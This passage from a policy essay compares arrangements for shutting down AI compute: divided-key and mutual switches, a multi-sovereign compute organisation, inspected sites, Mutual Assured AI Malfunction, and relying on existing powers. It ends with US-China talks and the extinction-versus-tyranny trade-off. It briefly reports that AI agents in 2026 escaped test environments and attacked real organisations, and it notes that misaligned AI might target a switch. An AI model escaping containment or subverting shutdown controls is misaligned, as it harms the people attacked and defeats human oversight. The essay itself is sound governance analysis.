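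Shared keys also leave the country dependent on foreign firmware, repairs and replacement chips, just as F-35 buyers depend on American updates. The offer would be more convincing if the United States also gave up some of its power to cut off supply, but the Chip Security Act and the November rule increase that power.

### Switches that each state holds over the other

Two rivals could instead each hold a switch over the other's compute. Neither would have to trust an international body, and each would hesitate to shut the other down for fear of retaliation. Expiring licences would suit this arrangement better than stop orders. If American chips needed Chinese signatures to keep running and Chinese chips needed American ones, either country could retaliate by withholding its signatures, so an attack on its command network could not prevent retaliation. But a network failure could also stop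 both countries' chips.

Retaliation would hurt the United States more than China because, on the Epoch AI figures, a mutual shutdown would stop about five times as much computing there. A state about to lose the AI race might even welcome a mutual shutdown. Either side might also use its switch by mistake. If each had a 2 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one did within ten years would be about one in three.

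Mutual switches would also do nothing about a dangerous system in a third country, unless the two countries extended them to chips everywhere. The two governments could then jointly shut down a smaller country's data centres, and nobody could retaliate. The arrangement also would not protect a company that both governments wanted to stop.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines an international organisation with powers that member states hold independently. The organisation would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI in a few secure facilities, develop AI there and monitor its use. It could punish violations by cutting off a member's access to models or computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could also trigger off-switches without the organisation's consent. As a last resort,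 a state could attack the facilities, which would be located far from cities to limit casualties.

The low threshold of 30 per cent, or three of seven members, makes it hard for a coalition to protect a dangerous project. As in the earlier table, a three-signature rule seldom fails in a real emergency but makes a wrongful order much easier. An alliance of three could stop anyone's chips at will. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half.

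The organisation would be the most tempting target for capture, because it would run the most advanced AI systems as well as most of the chips. Members could vote to pause its work, but if it were captured, the final check would be military force, which only some states have. The plan would also be harder to adopt than a simple switch, since the United States and China would have to move most of their advanced computing into shared facilities. Under the proposal, European states would press them to join, partly by announcing in advance when they might intervene. This pressure would be somewhat coercive, even though the plan is meant to protect states from coercion.

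### A few inspected sites, stopped by hand

States could also gather their larger clusters at a few inspected sites, as in MIRI's draft agreement, and have staff shut the machines down by hand. Nobody abroad would hold a key, so a government would have much less reason to avoid the chips.

The plan depends on finding every large site. If Anyone Builds It argues that this is feasible as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, because such a site uses as much power as a small city. It adds that even a bunker would leave traces, such as fuel deliveries. It roughly estimates that the diesel generators in the Cheyenne Mountain military complex in Colorado could run about 10,000 advanced chips, but would need a tanker of fuel every day. At that rate, 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day.

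The host government could still abuse its control of the buildings, for example by shutting out foreign customers or expelling the inspectors and restarting a forbidden run. The inspectors could spy. Other states could see a violation but would need sanctions or force to stop it. The website presents its ideas as first drafts and says that smaller clusters will become dangerous as algorithms improve. The main advantage over a remote switch is that an abuser would need people inside each building, which limits how many sites one false order could stop.

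### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States may be able to stop one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seems likely to give the rival dominance. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect this standoff to arise by default but do not want it to last indefinitely. They argue that states would have an incentive to become more open and accept verification, because this would make sabotage less likely.

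Suppose a state would gain G from a secret project that succeeds and lose C if a rival finds and destroys it, which happens with probability p. The project is worth starting when

(1 − p) × G > p × C.

If the state's expected gain equals its potential loss, deterrence works only when p is above 50 per cent. If the gain is four times the loss, p must be above 80 per cent. Deterrence therefore weakens as hiding places improve or the expected gain grows.

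Any state capable of sabotage could abuse this arrangement without needing keys or an agreed reason. The attack might leave no public record, the victim would have no panel to appeal to, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Weaker states would have little protection. MAIM also does little about terrorist groups, or about a company that loses control of its system before any rival notices. The same paper therefore proposes measures to track chips and keep advanced models from terrorists. Kellerman quotes its suggestion that a chip moved to an unauthorised area could switch itself off, so even this alternative includes a limited kill switch.

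### No switch at all

Without a new switch, intruders would have no keys to steal and rivals would have no reason to avoid the chips. Governments would still have export controls, court orders and influence over cloud companies, as the order against Anthropic in June showed. Those powers can be abused too, but governments usually need other people to carry them out, and those people can object. They also won't stop a dangerous system if its operator refuses to shut it down and nobody with legal authority can act in time.

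| Arrangement | Who could abuse it | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Central switch with divided keys | Enough keyholders acting together, or whoever controls the firmware | Systems on chips outside the scheme |
| Mutual switches | Either state, or both against a third | Systems in countries not covered |
| Compute organisation with state off-switches | The organisation, a minority bloc, or a state that attacks its sites | Small models and hidden chips |
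| Inspected sites | The host government, or inspectors who spy | A host that refuses, and models that need few chips |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Any state capable of sabotage | Hidden projects, terrorists and sudden accidents |
| No new switch | Governments and companies with existing powers | Systems whose operators cannot or will not stop them |

Inspected sites offer the best balance for the next few years. They give rivals less to fear than a remote switch would, and they use methods engineers already have. They would also leave a record of where the chips are, which any later agreement would need.

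### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have begun discussing AI emergencies, but published accounts of the talks describe no agreement on shutting down chips or data centres. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is meant for urgent communication about incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials had not yet settled the details, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported.

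After that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. But Trump told the regional summit in the same city that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

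Human control of weapons does not imply that a foreign government may switch off a data centre, and Trump's remarks make an international shutdown authority unlikely while he is in office. If a large cluster suddenly stopped, officials could still use the incident channel to tell the other side that the cause was a fault and not an attack.

### Which danger is greater

People who put the danger from AI first argue that a wrongful shutdown, unlike human extinction, can be reversed. *If Anyone Builds It* expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including the leaders who ordered it built, and warns that stopping its development becomes harder every month. From this point of view, a flawed switch is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. But MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open questions who should control an international off-switch, how to get other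 countries to agree to it, and how to secure it against hackers and misaligned AI.

People who are more afraid of concentrated power doubt that whoever controls the switch would use it only for safety. Kellerman calls American tracking and remote disabling an enormous transfer of power to one country. Ansari says that established AI companies could capture the controls and use them to suppress academic and open-source research, and that authoritarian governments could use them against their own people. Many countries have no advanced chips of their own and would have little say in how others used the switch.

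Suppose a switch lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by half a point. Someone who weighs only these two outcomes should support it unless they consider permanent tyranny more than twice as bad as extinction. Most of the public argument is about the two percentages rather than how bad the outcomes are relative to each other.

The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control for good. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can escape their test environments and attack real organisations, but people regained control each time, so both sides can cite them. The two sides also disagree about whether tyranny would be reversible. A false stop order ends when someone restarts the chips, but a government that used the switch to keep advanced AI for itself might become impossible to remove. Some supporters of a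 halt share this fear. Barnett and colleagues, for example, list an extreme concentration of power among the dangers of uncontrolled AI development.

The easiest disagreement to test is whether dangerous AI will continue to need many chips, because researchers can measure each year how many it takes to train and run a model with a given dangerous ability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the technology has already outgrown controls based on hardware. If dangerous systems can soon run on a few ordinary machines, a switch for large clusters won't reach them, and a switch that reached every machine would give its holder far more power to abuse. A switch or an inspection scheme can leave nearly everyone else's computers alone if dangerous systems still need 100,000 chips.
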